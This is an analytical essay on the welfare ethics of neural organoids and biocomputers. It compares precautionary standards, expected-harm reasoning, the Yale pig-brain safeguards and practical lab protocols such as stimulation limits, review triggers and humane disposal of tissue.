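For animal tissue, the clearest harm may come before anyone switches on the chip. To obtain embryonic neurons, a laboratory normally kills a pregnant mouse or rat and removes the embryos' brains. The embryos may be too immature to feel anything, but the mother can feel. Mature neurons don't divide, so new batches require new donors. Brain slices also come from freshly killed animals and usually survive for hours or days.

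Human stem cell lines avoid most of this because the cells keep dividing, so one donation of skin or blood can supply them for years. Mouse stem cell lines have the same advantage. Both may still depend on animals, since many organoid recipes include a gel extracted from tumours that laboratories grow in mice. A company that wanted to avoid harming animals would have to check its growth materials as well as its neurons.

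Welfare scientists who measured only the finished culture would miss any harm done to the animal that supplied the cells. A flat mouse culture and a flat human culture might be equally incapable of suffering, yet making the mouse culture could have involved killing a sentient animal.

### Rodents that carry human organoids

Researchers also transplant human organoids into the brains of living animals, mostly rodents, where the tissue gains a blood supply. The main welfare subject is then the resulting animal, which, as Birch says, is clearly sentient because the host already was. It is uncertain how the new tissue changes what the animal can feel and what it needs.

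The Nuffield Council on Bioethics warns that a transplant could cause an animal an unfamiliar kind of pain that staff might not notice. It cites a recommendation that scientists systematically monitor the animals for new behaviour. They can do this with a rat because, unlike an organoid in a dish, it eats, sleeps, explores and avoids things.

### One laboratory, three components

Birch wants any protection for organoids to be consistent with the treatment of animals, drawing on the philosopher Daniel Steel's view that precautions against different risks must be consistent with one another. Society allows research on mice, which nearly everyone accepts are sentient, and on insects, which may well be. Restricting organoids more severely on much weaker evidence could push researchers back towards experiments on animals. Birch calls an indiscriminate preference for using whole sentient animals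 over organoids that are only potentially sentient "unwarranted".

Suppose one laboratory keeps a human cortical organoid on a chip, a flat culture of neurons from mouse embryos, and a living cockroach with electrodes in its antennae.

| Component | Evidence that it is sentient | Main welfare concern |
|---|---|---|
| Human organoid | Weak: it has no working brainstem, senses or body | A speculative risk of bad experiences |
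| Mouse culture | Weaker still: it has almost none of a brain's structure | The death of the pregnant mouse |
| Cockroach | Strong enough to make it a sentience candidate | Surgery, unpleasant stimulation and early death |

A laboratory concerned about suffering should start with the cockroach and the mouse. Limiting an organoid's training sessions while operating on cockroaches without anaesthetic would be inconsistent, and so would treating a mouse culture as harmless without considering the mouse that supplied the cells. Many teams do anaesthetise their insects. The beetle study *Burst Stimulation for Sustained Locomotion Control and Autonomous Navigation* did so "regardless of the ongoing debate about their capacity to feel pain".

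Formal oversight is less consistent. *Braking and Body Angles Control of an Insect-Computer Hybrid Robot* (2021) reports that its beetles needed no ethics approval, whereas an animal-care committee in Shenzhen approved the cockroach electrode implants in *Toward generic control for soft robotic systems* (2025).

Consistency alone doesn't determine how much protection the laboratory should give, because it could be consistent by neglecting all three components equally. Birch avoids this with a separate principle, that it is reckless or negligent to create risks of suffering for a sentience candidate without considering proportionate precautions. This gives the laboratory a reason to treat the cockroach better, but not the organoid until the evidence changes. If the organoid became a candidate too, the laboratory would have to compare two uncertain cases, and Birch accepts that nobody could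 put agreed probabilities on them.

Someone who thinks human tissue deserves special respect could still ask for rules about consent or dignified disposal, but human origin doesn't make the organoid any more likely to suffer than the cockroach.

Birch's warning against excessive caution also applies less strongly to biocomputers than to medical research, where an organoid that models a disease may replace an experiment on a mouse. Organoids that recognise Braille letters or play a video game are mostly alternatives to ordinary computer chips, so restricting their use would rarely lead to more animal use. The exception is a project that would otherwise use neurons from mouse embryos, where switching to a human cell line would spare the donors.

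## What is owed to tissue that might be sentient?

Most people who write about organoid ethics agree that tissue which might be sentient deserves some protection, and that it deserves more as the evidence gets stronger. They disagree about how much evidence is needed before anyone is obliged to act, and about which purposes could justify the risk. The neural cultures and organoids in use today don't meet most of the proposed standards of evidence. If future tissue did, a company selling computing power would find the risk harder to justify than a medical laboratory, because ordinary chips can already do most of that computing.

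### How much evidence is enough?

A precautionary approach means taking proportionate protective measures before anyone has established that something is sentient. For example, Birch and Browning (2021) write in *Neural Organoids and the Precautionary Principle* that governments should not wait for certainty that octopuses are sentient before regulating experiments on them. Birch and Browning want the same approach for organoids, with a deliberately low bar. Regulators should take proportionate measures if an organoid contains structures that are sufficient for conscious experience in humans according to at least one serious and credible theory.

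Björn Merker's theory that the midbrain may be able to produce experience by itself shows how low this bar is. Birch and Browning grant that the theory has few supporters and fairly weak evidence. But nobody can rule it out, so an organoid with a working midbrain of the right kind would qualify for protection. Scientists would then have to justify experiments on it much as they justify experiments on animals, and use simpler tissue where that would be enough. In 2021 Birch and Browning thought the technology had not reached this point, but they wanted governments to prepare because regulation changes slowly.

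Niikawa and colleagues go further, proposing that researchers should treat organoids as conscious wherever treating them as unconscious might harm them. Federico Zilio and Andrea Lavazza have made a similar proposal, and Browning and Veit (2023) welcomed its precautionary approach in a commentary. But anyone who simply assumes that an organoid is conscious has no way to judge how much a precaution is worth.

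Croxford and Bayne think that precaution requires "reasonable suspicion" of consciousness, meaning that consciousness is a live possibility on assumptions that experts broadly share. Newborn babies, some patients with severe brain damage and many animals meet this condition. They think a bare possibility is not enough, because some accounts take seriously the possibility that plants, large language models or even expander graphs (well-connected mathematical networks) are conscious, and a precautionary approach that covered all of these would be implausibly broad. They also argue that no single theory of consciousness can supply reasonable suspicion.

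The two standards would give different answers for an assembloid with a working midbrain. Merker's theory alone would be enough for Birch and Browning, but not for Croxford and Bayne.

Both standards depend on judgement. Birch and Browning's rule would cover nearly every organoid if integrated information theory counts as "serious and credible", which is one reason it matters that Birch later excluded the full version of that theory. Under Croxford and Bayne's standard, tissue could suffer for years before enough experts on consciousness shared the relevant assumptions, because they agree about so little. Birch and Browning's lower bar makes more sense for minor precautions, such as keeping better records, and Croxford and Bayne's higher bar for drastic ones, such as closing a research programme.

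### Three arguments for possible sentience

*Neural Organoids: How should we handle the Possibility of Sentience?*, published in the *Cambridge Quarterly of Healthcare Ethics* in April 2026, takes a position close to Croxford and Bayne's. It examines three ways of arguing that an organoid could be sentient and finds all three inadequate.

Cortical organoids lack nociceptors and can't show behaviour that suggests pain, such as tending a wound, which weakens the argument for their sentience by analogy with animals such as insects. The paper also rejects learned responses as evidence, because an organoid that learned to give itself a painkiller might be responding to an input it didn't feel. Phenol attracts one species of bacterium and repels another, but nobody takes this as evidence that either species feels pleasure or pain.

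Most well-supported theories of consciousness assume a brain with specialised regions, so measures based on them may be unreliable in tissue that lacks such regions.

The last argument relies on panpsychism. If every neuron is conscious, then organoids contain consciousness. But we would still not know whether an organoid's experience is good or bad, or whether there is enough of it to matter. To find out, a panpsychist would have to rely on comparisons with animals or theories of brain function, and would face the same difficulties as everyone else.

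The paper concludes that restrictions are justified only once there is a "non-trivial empirical likelihood" that a type of organoid can have experiences that feel good or bad. It warns that people who call sentience "possible" often shift between meaning "not impossible" and meaning "likely". The warning is useful because much of the disagreement about precaution comes from that ambiguity. The paper's argument about analogy is weaker. An organoid in a dish couldn't tend a wound even if it were in agony, so the fact that it doesn't is no evidence that it feels nothing.

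### Koplin and Savulescu's conditions

Koplin and Savulescu base restrictions on the capacities that an organoid could plausibly have. They judge which organoids might be conscious by comparing them with a developing fetus. By some estimates, consciousness begins at around 25 weeks of gestation and pain at around 30. They set the threshold at 20 weeks as a precaution, so an organoid that resembled a younger brain would need no extra protection.

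Birch and Browning don't share this confidence. Other researchers have suggested treating fetuses as possibly sentient from 12 weeks, when the first fibres from the thalamus reach the layer beneath the cortex. Birch and Browning also think evidence from organoids should eventually inform policy on fetuses, rather than the reverse, because scientists know little about when fetuses become sentient, partly because they can't ethically experiment on them. This objection is convincing. Koplin and Savulescu themselves call the fetal comparison coarse and would like better measures.

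Their conditions for research do not depend on the 20-week line, however. If an organoid is conscious, or plausibly could be, they would allow an experiment only if:

1. its purpose is important enough to outweigh the expected costs, including harm to the organoids
2. researchers could not do it with non-conscious organoids or other non-sentient material
3. it uses no more organoids than the research question requires
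4. the organoids have no greater potential to suffer than the research requires
5. its design keeps possible suffering to a minimum
6. it causes no severe, long-term suffering, unless some critically important purpose makes that necessary.

The conditions come partly from the 3Rs (replacement, reduction and refinement), the standard principles for the humane use of animals in research. Koplin and Savulescu think the 3Rs are incomplete without a requirement that an experiment be worth the harm it causes. They take that requirement, and the limit on severe suffering, from Tom Beauchamp and David DeGrazia's principles for animal research.

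These conditions would permit some harmful experiments on conscious tissue. Koplin and Savulescu argue that absolute prohibitions on harm protect only persons, who have capacities such as rationality and moral agency, and that an organoid in a dish is unlikely to develop these capacities. Most societies also allow experiments on mice, which are conscious. Koplin and Savulescu suggest editing an organoid's genes so that it can't feel pain.

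Koplin and Savulescu think the protection owed to an organoid should grow with its abilities. They think more advanced abilities could develop if researchers connected organoids to muscles or robotic bodies, as makers of biocomputers may want to do. They therefore propose that researchers screen organoids for any advanced abilities they could plausibly develop, and then meet the needs that come with those abilities. These might include a stimulating environment or even company, though for now it is hard to imagine what company would mean for a piece of tissue on a chip.

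### Mistakes in the other direction

Precaution can also be mistaken. In *Against the Precautionary Approach to Moral Status*, Żuradzki (2021) complains that many authors worry only about denying moral status to something that has it, and overlook the downsides of granting it to something that doesn't. Żuradzki discusses organoids and other substitutes for living human brains, and considers what would follow if they had a higher moral status than ordinary laboratory animals.

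| Decision | They have this status | They lack it |
|---|---|---|
| Allow the research | Significant harm, with expected social benefits | No harm, with expected social benefits |
| Ban the research | No harm and no benefits | No harm and no benefits |

If neural tissue lacks moral status, banning research on it gives up the benefits without protecting anything. Żuradzki asks why a decision-maker should prefer that mistake to wrongly allowing the research, even when the chance that the tissue has moral status is very slight.

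This is a good question for someone who wants a ban, but it has less force against Birch and Browning, who want regulation that lets research continue. Żuradzki sets aside the option of limiting research "for simplicity's sake", but most supporters of precaution propose limits. Whether a limit is worthwhile depends on how much harm it might prevent and how much of a burden it imposes, so it helps to put numbers on both.

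### A thousand units

Suppose a company runs 1,000 identical biocomputers. All the numbers in this example are invented. Expected-harm reasoning multiplies four quantities:

expected harm = N × p × i × t

N is the number of units, and p is the probability that their tissue is sentient and dislikes its training. The intensity, i, measures how bad the training would feel, on a scale where 1 is a mouse in moderate pain. The duration, t, is the number of hours each unit spends in training per year. With a probability of 1 in 1,000, an intensity of 0.1 and 2,000 hours of training, the result is

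1,000 × 0.001 × 0.1 × 2,000 = 200

The expected harm is therefore 200 mouse-hours a year, as much as 20 mice in moderate pain for ten hours each.

The next table changes one input at a time and leaves the others as they were.

| Input | Range of guesses (invented) | Expected harm, in mouse-hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| Number of units | 1,000, because the company can count them | 200 |
| Hours of training | 500 to 4,000 | 50 to 400 |
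| Intensity | 0.01 to 1 | 20 to 2,000 |
| Probability | 1 in a million to 1 in 20 | 0.2 to 10,000 |

Varying the probability across its range changes the result by a factor of 50,000, compared with 100 for intensity and eight for hours of training. The probability is also the input with the least evidence behind it. A company could choose a tiny probability to get a reassuring total, or a campaigner could choose 1 in 20 to get an alarming one, and neither could prove the other wrong.

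The total also doesn't show how the risk is distributed. The company makes all its units from the same cells by the same method, so probably either all of them are sentient or none are. If so, there is a 99.9% chance that no harm occurs and a 0.1% chance that 1,000 units suffer for a combined 200,000 mouse-hours a year. A regulator especially anxious to avoid disasters would take this more seriously than a certain harm of 200 mouse-hours a year.

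A threshold rule, by contrast, ignores the scale of the expected harm. Suppose it protects only tissue with at least a 1% chance of being sentient. The company's tissue falls below that threshold, so the company would not have to do anything, even if it ran a million units with an expected harm of 200,000 mouse-hours. Yet a single assembloid with a 5% chance of sentience would get full protection during one hour of training, although the expected harm would be only 0.005 mouse-hours.

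Expected-harm reasoning has the opposite fault, because it gives weight to any probability, however weak its basis. If someone assigned a one-in-a-billion chance to suffering in thermostats, enough thermostats would matter more than a laboratory full of mice. Croxford and Bayne raise the same problem about plants and language models.

The two methods work best together. A threshold can determine whether the evidence is good enough to take seriously, and scale, intensity and duration can then determine how much protection is proportionate. Birch's later proposal has roughly this structure, although its threshold isn't a percentage. Some decisions don't require an estimate of the probability. Halving the hours of training halves the expected harm whether p is 1 in 20 or 1 in a million, so a company can know that one schedule is safer than another without knowing whether either is dangerous.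 It needs the probability only to decide whether the safer schedule is worth its cost.

### McKeown's dilemma

Because so much depends on how likely the tissue is to be sentient, researchers have reason to study where sentience begins. The ethicist Alex McKeown describes a dilemma in doing so. To learn which organoids can suffer, researchers may have to create some that do. If they don't, they may cause suffering by accident because they won't know which organoids to avoid creating.

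McKeown considers two options. Researchers could try to create conscious tissue, find out what consciousness requires, and keep later organoids below that point. This might harm a few organoids to spare many. Or they could continue with medical research, accept that they may eventually create tissue that suffers, and make no commitment to stop if they do.

McKeown chooses the second option for two reasons. Research on brain disorders will probably need increasingly complex assembloids, so knowing where consciousness began would not keep scientists below that point. Some studies may also need tissue that has experiences. Researchers already use organoids to study post-traumatic stress disorder, but a chemical reading from an organoid can't show what the distress is like. McKeown admits that this position puts human welfare first and is open to the charge of speciesism, or giving less weight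 to other beings' suffering because they are not human.

Neither reason applies to biocomputers. Their makers need tissue that processes signals, and nobody has shown that the tissue has to feel anything to do so. If scientists discovered where sentience begins, engineers could stay below that point and lose at most some performance.

The more basic problem with the deliberate search is that nobody could tell when it had succeeded. With current measurements, researchers might produce conscious tissue, cause it to suffer and learn nothing from it. Improving the measurements in people and animals first would reduce that risk but not remove the dilemma, because someone would eventually have to try them on tissue that might be conscious. But researchers would not have to hurt the tissue to find out whether it has experiences, and they could use very few organoids and keep the experiments very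 short.

### What protection could cost

The most widely accepted benefits of neural organoids are medical. Researchers have already used them to study how the Zika virus causes abnormally small brains, and to investigate autism and schizophrenia. Most laboratory tests check whether a drug changes what neurons look like or how they fire. Kagan, Gyngell and colleagues argue in *The Technology, Opportunities and Challenges of Synthetic Biological Intelligence* that closed-loop systems, in which a culture performs a task, could also show whether a drug changes how well the neurons process information. They add that researchers still have to check whether such results would predict what happens in patients.

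Organoids might also spare animals from experiments. Kagan and colleagues appeal to a "subsidiarity principle", under which scientists should run each test on whatever has the lowest moral status. Ishida and colleagues share Birch's worry that restricting organoid research could lead to more experiments on animals.

It is uncertain whether organoids will spare animals from research. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics notes that some researchers doubt organoids can replace animals in the near future, and that transplanting organoids into animals could increase demand for animals. Many organoid recipes also use a gel made from mouse tumours. By the Council's figures, one mouse supplies enough gel for between 64 and 192 organoids, so a laboratory that grew 1,000 organoids this way would use between about five and 16 mice. Those mice are certainly sentient, so replacing the gel would reduce suffering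 more dependably than most precautions for the organoids themselves.

Lower energy use is the benefit that developers most often claim for biocomputing. Cortical Labs says on its website that biocomputing uses less energy and learns from smaller datasets than conventional computing does. Kagan and colleagues compare the human brain, which runs on about 20 watts, with Fujitsu's K supercomputer, which needed 9.9 million watts. They conclude that moving even a small share of the world's computing to neurons could help limit climate change.

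The comparison shows what a whole brain can do, but a CL1 draws more power than a human brain and holds far fewer neurons. The one that played *DOOM* used more than half a million times as much power per neuron as a brain does. Much of that power presumably goes to electronics and life support, whose power use might not rise in proportion to the number of neurons. But until a biocomputer does a useful job with less energy than a conventional chip would need, the environmental benefit is unproven and deserves less weight than the medical benefits, which researchers have begun to deliver.

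### Does computing justify as much risk as medicine?

Medicine and computing differ most in how well they meet Koplin and Savulescu's second condition, that nothing non-sentient could do the job. A scientist who wants to know how a mutation disrupts the growth of human neurons may have no good alternative to human neurons. For recognising Braille letters, software is a good alternative. In the Bristol experiment, it did almost as well without any organoids as with three.

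Ishida and colleagues use a similar test of proportionality. They ask whether the goal is important, whether the method suits it, whether a better option exists, and whether the method goes further than the goal requires. The more likely an experiment is to produce sentience, the stronger its justification must be. A video game played by tissue that might suffer would fail the first question. A rescue robot might pass if living neurons could guide it and no chip could, but nobody has built such a robot.

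Computing also tends to increase the expected harm. A medical study uses a limited number of organoids and ends when researchers have their answer, whereas a successful computing product sells in growing numbers and runs for as long as customers will pay. Competition would also push companies to make their tissue more capable, and more capable tissue might also be able to suffer more.

Developers can reply that the two uses support each other. The same CL1 can run a game or test an epilepsy drug, and Kagan and colleagues argue that companies have a commercial reason to lower prices, which would help medical researchers too. This is a fair reason not to judge a machine by its most frivolous use, but it doesn't justify every use, because a company could sell to medical researchers and still refuse other work.

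To do that, the company would have to know what its customers were doing. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics reports that FinalSpark charges about $1,000 a month for remote access to its organoids and doesn't require users to say what they intend to do with them. This probably harms nobody with today's tissue. If the tissue became a plausible candidate for sentience, a company that didn't ask couldn't apply any test that depends on an experiment's purpose.

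### Stop the industry early, or let it proceed?

Some advocates want to stop commercial biocomputing before it grows. One, writing under a pseudonym, compares its possible future with factory farming. The writer accepts that devices like the CL1 may have little or no moral value, but fears that once companies compete to sell biocomputing, those willing to exploit possibly conscious systems will take business from those that refuse. By then, the writer expects, investors and customers will resist any restriction. The writer suggests a global moratorium on widespread sales of such products, but leaves open whether the research should continue.

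Part of this case is strategic. Voters may find it easier to imagine sentience in human brain cells than in software, so the writer hopes that rules for neural tissue would set a precedent for protecting digital minds. That is a poor reason to restrict biocomputers. If people adopted a rule because the cells were human, legislators would learn to consider what something is made of instead of whether there is evidence that it can suffer.

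The argument about timing is stronger. The industry is still small, so a moratorium now would disrupt far less than one imposed later. But if present tissue feels nothing, a moratorium would protect nobody, and the case for it would rest entirely on a prediction about how companies and governments will behave. Birch proposes waiting for evidence instead. If research produced organoids that were candidates for sentience, a moratorium or an indefinite ban on making that type might be appropriate, while work on simpler tissue could continue.

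Ishida and colleagues, whose joint first authors include Brett Kagan and Julian Koplin, doubt that even sentience would justify a complete ban on research. Like Birch, they appeal to consistency with animal experiments. This argument can persuade only people who accept those experiments. Someone could consistently oppose both kinds of research, a position the paper mentions but sets aside for practical reasons.

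The developers make their own case in a paper by Kagan and colleagues, who include Julian Savulescu and other ethicists. They favour "anticipatory governance", which means steering a technology towards good outcomes while much about it is still uncertain. Scientists would agree on what words like "sentience" mean, look for metrics that track morally important properties, and discuss the limits with the public. Kagan and colleagues prefer this to "obstructive precautionary measures" that neglect the possible benefits. They add that scientists will probably discover the right metrics only by developing the technology further. Kagan owns shares in Cortical Labs, which is again a conflict of interest.

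Savulescu's part in this is compatible with the six conditions he wrote with Koplin, because they apply only to tissue that could plausibly be conscious. But the developers' paper does not name any finding that would make a company stop. Its claim about measurement also supports less than it seems to. Scientists may well need to build more complex tissue to learn how to test it, but they can do that in laboratories without selling it to the public.

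In an interview, Kagan called it "very unlikely" that the company's systems would become conscious. If they did, he said, people would have to decide whether it was right to run tests on them, and he pointed out that people already test on animals and eat them. The pseudonymous writer takes this as a sign that the company might continue even if its systems were conscious, and notes that its leaders have not committed to halting sales if their tissue turns out to suffer.

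Such a commitment would address much of the worry about timing without banning anything today. Before a company's revenue depends on a type of tissue, it could announce what evidence would make it withdraw that tissue. If Kagan is right about how unlikely consciousness is, the promise would put very little of Cortical Labs' business at risk.

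## What would proper treatment involve in practice?

The flat cultures in today's biocomputers need little more than a careful laboratory already provides: healthy cells, willing donors, good records and a plan for stopping the experiment. The plan matters because a promise to withdraw sentient tissue means little unless staff watch for signs of sentience and know what to do if they see one. Organoids and assembloids that came closer to sentience would need stricter measures, the most reliable of which is to grow the tissue without certain parts.

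### The 3Rs in a biocomputer

Browning and Veit suggest applying the 3Rs of animal research (replacement, reduction and refinement) to organoids that are plausibly sentient. They stress that finding an organoid sentient wouldn't automatically rule out using it.

Browning and Veit define replacement as using simpler, non-sentient organoids wherever a fully developed one isn't necessary. In a biocomputer, the first substitute to try is silicon, which is already enough for a task such as reading Braille. Software can also replace tissue while users debug their programs, as it did when Buntz ran the *DOOM* code. If a project still needs living neurons, the next choice is a flat culture, then a single organoid, and an assembloid only if nothing simpler works.

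Reduction means using less tissue, by designing experiments carefully and dropping those whose benefits don't justify the possible harm. The grid-world team used short runs to rule out most of its settings before the longer tests, which saved many hours of stimulation. FinalSpark could save organoids by making each one on an array separately replaceable, since its staff now discard active organoids along with failed ones. Laboratories should count hours of training as well as units of tissue. Ten cultures that train for 1,000 hours each and 20 that train for 500 hours each both total 10,000 hours, so if training felt bad, using ten cultures instead of 20 would prevent no suffering.

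Refinement means changing procedures and housing to minimise harm. It is the hardest of the three to apply, because nobody knows what an organoid would find unpleasant. Browning and Veit treat that ignorance as a reason to be especially careful about conditions that might do unforeseen harm. They also expect a sentient organoid to have simple experiences and basic needs, so its housing requirements might not be very demanding. They are probably right about the needs, but even simple needs can be hard to identify in an organoid that can't communicate them.

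### Would a one-year limit help?

Organoids roughly follow the timetable of a developing brain, so Browning and Veit suggest that a precautionary approach might allow laboratories to keep them for only "perhaps one year". They accept that the figure may look arbitrary now, but think a cut-off could become useful as sentience becomes more likely.

A one-year limit would barely affect today's biocomputers. In 2024, even FinalSpark's longest-lived organoids died well before that age, and the grid-world cultures would still have had nine months for work once they matured. The limit would affect medical research more, because it would end experiments on how human neurons mature over longer periods. *Toward Global Oversight of Human Neural Organoid and Assembloid Research*, the report of the 2025 Asilomar Conference in California, mentions published accounts of organoids that survived for nearly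 two years, and Paola Arlotta's laboratory has kept some alive for five.

Age is also a poor guide to risk. A flat culture doesn't grow a brainstem as it ages, and an assembloid with a working brainstem could become a sentience candidate well before it is a year old. A laboratory could also join several 11-month-old organoids and call the result new, so an age limit would have to apply to the oldest part.

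A strict age limit would also increase the number of organoids used. Suppose a company has room for 100 organoids that would each live for two years. It needs about 50 new ones a year. If it has to destroy them at one year, it needs 100. Destroying them earlier might prevent some tissue from becoming sentient, but if the tissue was already sentient at six months, twice as many subjects would die each year. It makes more sense to review the tissue at one year and let staff keep any that hasn't changed in a worrying way.

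### Leaving the risky parts out

Laboratories can avoid some risks when they decide what to grow. The table compares the main choices for a biocomputer.

| Limit | Protection | Likely cost to computing |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Weak, because small brains can be sentient | Small while poor oxygen supply limits growth anyway |
| Age | Weak for flat cultures, better for organoids | Almost none at present lifespans |
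| Connected regions | Good, if it keeps out regions that sentience may need | Sometimes large |
| No pain pathway | Good against pain, but not other bad feelings | None known |
| No arousal circuits | Strongest, if Birch is right about the brainstem | Unknown |
| No reward circuits | Removes a possible basis for both pleasure and displeasure | Possibly slower learning |

The limit on size restricts researchers little now, because organoids without blood vessels can grow to only a few millimetres. It may restrict them more if attempts to add vessels succeed. Participants at the 2025 Asilomar Conference heard that success could substantially increase both size and complexity.

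The best evidence that welfare precautions can reduce performance concerns connections between organoids. In the Tokyo experiment, only the networks of three joined organoids came to respond differently to two signals, so a ban on joining organoids would have prevented that result. But the Bristol team improved its accuracy by pooling the outputs of three unconnected organoids. The tasks were too different for a direct comparison, so pooling may not always be a substitute. Pooling is still worth trying first, because it adds computing power without building a larger piece of tissue that might have experiences.

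When a laboratory connects organoids, the brain regions they represent matter more than how many there are. Assembloids usually join two to four types of organoid, and attendees at the 2025 Asilomar Conference heard that nothing prevents scientists from adding more. An assembloid of cortex, thalamus and brainstem would have several of the parts whose absence makes today's organoids poor candidates for sentience, while one made from three pieces of cortex would still lack a brainstem.

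Stanford researchers built a pain pathway to study pain, and a biocomputer has no obvious use for one. Arousal circuits are a harder case because engineers might benefit from them. The ferret slices gave more complex responses once researchers had aroused them, and software that reads complicated patterns might work better with such tissue. A company that left out the brainstem for safety would also have to avoid imitating it in software, because Birch's rule covers artificial substitutes.

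### The precedent of the pig brains

Researchers at Yale have already worked with neural tissue that might have regained awareness, and they planned for that possibility. In *Restoration of brain circulation and cellular functions hours postmortem*, Vrselja, Daniele and colleagues (2019) describe reviving some functions in the brains of pigs slaughtered for food. Four hours after death, they connected each of 32 brains to BrainEx, a system that pumped a blood substitute through the brain's vessels at body temperature for six hours. They had used many other brains to develop the method.

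The brains consumed oxygen and glucose, their blood vessels responded to a drug, and fewer of their cells died than in untreated brains. Neurons in slices cut afterwards could still fire. But electrodes on the surface of the whole brains never recorded organised activity.

The team used several safeguards:

- The blood substitute contained drugs that block neurons from firing.
- Electrodes monitored each brain throughout the experiment.
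- Anaesthetics were ready, and staff could also cool the brain, if organised activity returned.

Vrselja and colleagues say that they did not aim to maintain awareness, and that anyone who does aim to should first face a more extensive ethical review. Medical Xpress (2019) reports that the researchers had agreed in advance that such work would need standards and oversight. Yale had decided that work on dead animals fell outside its animal committee's remit, so the usual animal-welfare review did not impose the study's safeguards.

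The drugs also had practical purposes. Scientific American's *Brain Restoration System Explores Hazy Territory between Being Dead or Alive* explains that an active brain would need far more energy, and that firing can damage neurons. The team never ran the experiment without the drugs, so it could not tell whether the drugs kept the brains silent.

A later experiment suggests that the four-hour delay might have been enough to prevent alpha and beta waves from returning. Guo, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Liver protects neuron viability and electrocortical activity in post-cardiac arrest brain injury*, also pumped fluid through isolated pig brains, but used whole blood and sometimes connected a pig's liver to the circuit. When the brains had gone only 10 to 14 minutes without blood, the waves returned within an hour, and in all five brains with a liver attached they lasted the full six hours.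 They also returned and lasted in all five brains that had gone 50 minutes without blood, but never appeared after four hours without it.

Guo and colleagues note that researchers associate these waves with conscious activity. The Yale team would have treated them as a signal to intervene, whereas in the later study they counted as a sign that the brain was recovering. A safeguard that one laboratory adopts voluntarily doesn't bind other laboratories.

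In *Precautionary Principle and Post-Mortem Brain Resuscitation*, Long and Resnik (2025) call for stronger precautions for revived brains because they were once conscious. They recommend constant anaesthesia and propose considering an operation that destroys a small region involved in the unpleasantness of pain. For short experiments, they also suggest opioids to ease possible boredom or loneliness. They admit that each measure could go wrong. For example, a brain might develop a tolerance to the anaesthetic, and it couldn't show that a drug was making it feel sick.

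They also think that other writers have been too cautious about small organoids, so they wouldn't want these measures on every chip. But their general principle is useful for biocomputers: even an unlikely theory of consciousness can justify a precaution that imposes little burden.

A biocomputer can't copy the part of the Yale plan that kept neurons from firing, because it needs them to fire in order to compute. Its operators can still record activity continuously, keep a means of silencing the tissue ready, and agree in advance on what would make them stop. They would need a more specific warning sign than Yale's, which was any organised activity in the silenced pig brain, because a working culture is active all the time.

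### Daily operation

The evidence for limiting stimulation concerns cell health. Pulses that leave electrical charge behind can damage tissue, and DishBrain's cultures did not tolerate sessions much longer than an hour, probably because of heat and water loss. Each laboratory would need to test its own equipment, because better housing might make longer sessions safe.

The machine should enforce these limits so that a user's program can't override them. A ceiling on current is especially useful as tissue ages on the chip and needs more current to respond. Operators could easily keep turning the current up, as others did with the pulse frequency for tiring cockroaches, but with a ceiling in place someone has to find out why the tissue stopped responding.

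Rest is harder to justify as a welfare measure. It gives the tissue time to cool and recover its water, but nobody knows whether sentient tissue would find a lack of stimulation pleasant. Koplin and Savulescu worry about sensory deprivation, and DishBrain's firing was more disordered after silence than after noise. Rest should therefore mean only a break in stimulation. Using drugs or pulses to make tissue alternate between sleep and waking would add one of the features that Birch considers evidence that a system is a sentience candidate.

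Staff should log every stimulation pattern, each culture's total hours of training, any faults, and the time and cause of the culture's death. If researchers later found that a certain pattern activated distress circuits, they could use the log to identify which tissue had received it. The log would also show whether a company was using less tissue or only fewer units.

When a remote user runs an experiment, each party should be responsible for what it controls. The user chooses the task and should state its purpose, which FinalSpark doesn't currently require. The operator controls the hardware and can see the tissue's condition, so it should be responsible for limiting stimulation and for stopping the experiment when something goes wrong. If a language model chooses the pulses, as one can on FinalSpark's platform, the operator should know which person set it up and can stop it.

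### What should trigger a review?

Participants at the 2025 Asilomar Conference proposed four things to work on:

1. Compare organoids with simple animals that show evidence of sentience.
2. Track features such as sustained rhythms, responses to stimuli and signs that tissue represents internal states.
3. Develop better theories of how neural organisation relates to morally important capacities.
4. Decide which combinations of size, complexity and function should lead to a mandatory ethical review instead of a simple report.

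They set no numerical thresholds and left those to longer academic discussion. A company that wants triggers now has to choose its own and revise them as the science improves.

The second item needs changing for biocomputers. Engineers train cultures to respond to stimuli, and slices of ferret cortex produce sustained rhythms on their own, so a trigger based on responses or rhythms would go off constantly. A change from the tissue's normal pattern would be more informative, especially if several changes occurred together. The comparison with animals should cover how the tissue is organised as well as how many neurons it has.

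If a team plans to add a thalamus or a brainstem, or to give young tissue a body to control, that plan should trigger a review before the team grows any tissue. Reviewing plans is more reliable than waiting for a suspicious recording, because scientists don't yet know which recordings would show sentience.

If a worrying pattern does appear in a running system, the operator could take these steps:

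1. Stop the training but keep the life support and recording on.
2. Look for ordinary causes, such as low oxygen, a faulty electrode or seizure-like firing.
3. Check other units grown from the same cells, and pause them too if they show the same pattern.
4. Ask reviewers from outside the company to examine the records before training resumes.
5. If the reviewers think sentience is a realistic possibility, let them decide whether to keep the tissue without training it, silence it or end its life.

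Staff can reasonably investigate a flat culture before silencing anything, because the alarm is probably false and silencing would interrupt the activity they need to examine. If the tissue is an assembloid with a brainstem, they would be justified in following the Yale team's approach of suppressing the activity immediately and investigating afterwards.

### When the work ends

Death does not deprive a culture of anything if it cannot feel. If it could have good experiences, death would deprive it of any future ones, but it would also end any bad ones. Painlessly destroying tissue that suffered during every training session might therefore be better for it than more training. People who value conscious existence for its own sake would still see a loss. The 2025 Asilomar Conference left open how to think about creating and destroying neural tissue specifically for computing.

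When an organoid's work ends, a company could retire it instead of killing it. FinalSpark's organoids can live for years on a shaker, and keeping a few there would cost little. But retirement would conflict with any strict age limit, and nobody could say whether the organoid was better off. There is little reason to retire today's tissue, which probably feels nothing.

If tissue might be sentient, staff should use a drug to stop its neurons firing before they destroy it. Vrselja and colleagues note that in a whole animal, global brain activity and consciousness disappear within seconds once blood stops flowing. An organoid on a chip gets its oxygen from the surrounding liquid, so it could fail more gradually when the pump is switched off. Starved neurons lose control of their voltage and release harmful amounts of glutamate, a chemical that excites other neurons. Stopping the firing first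 would reduce the risk of a bad experience.

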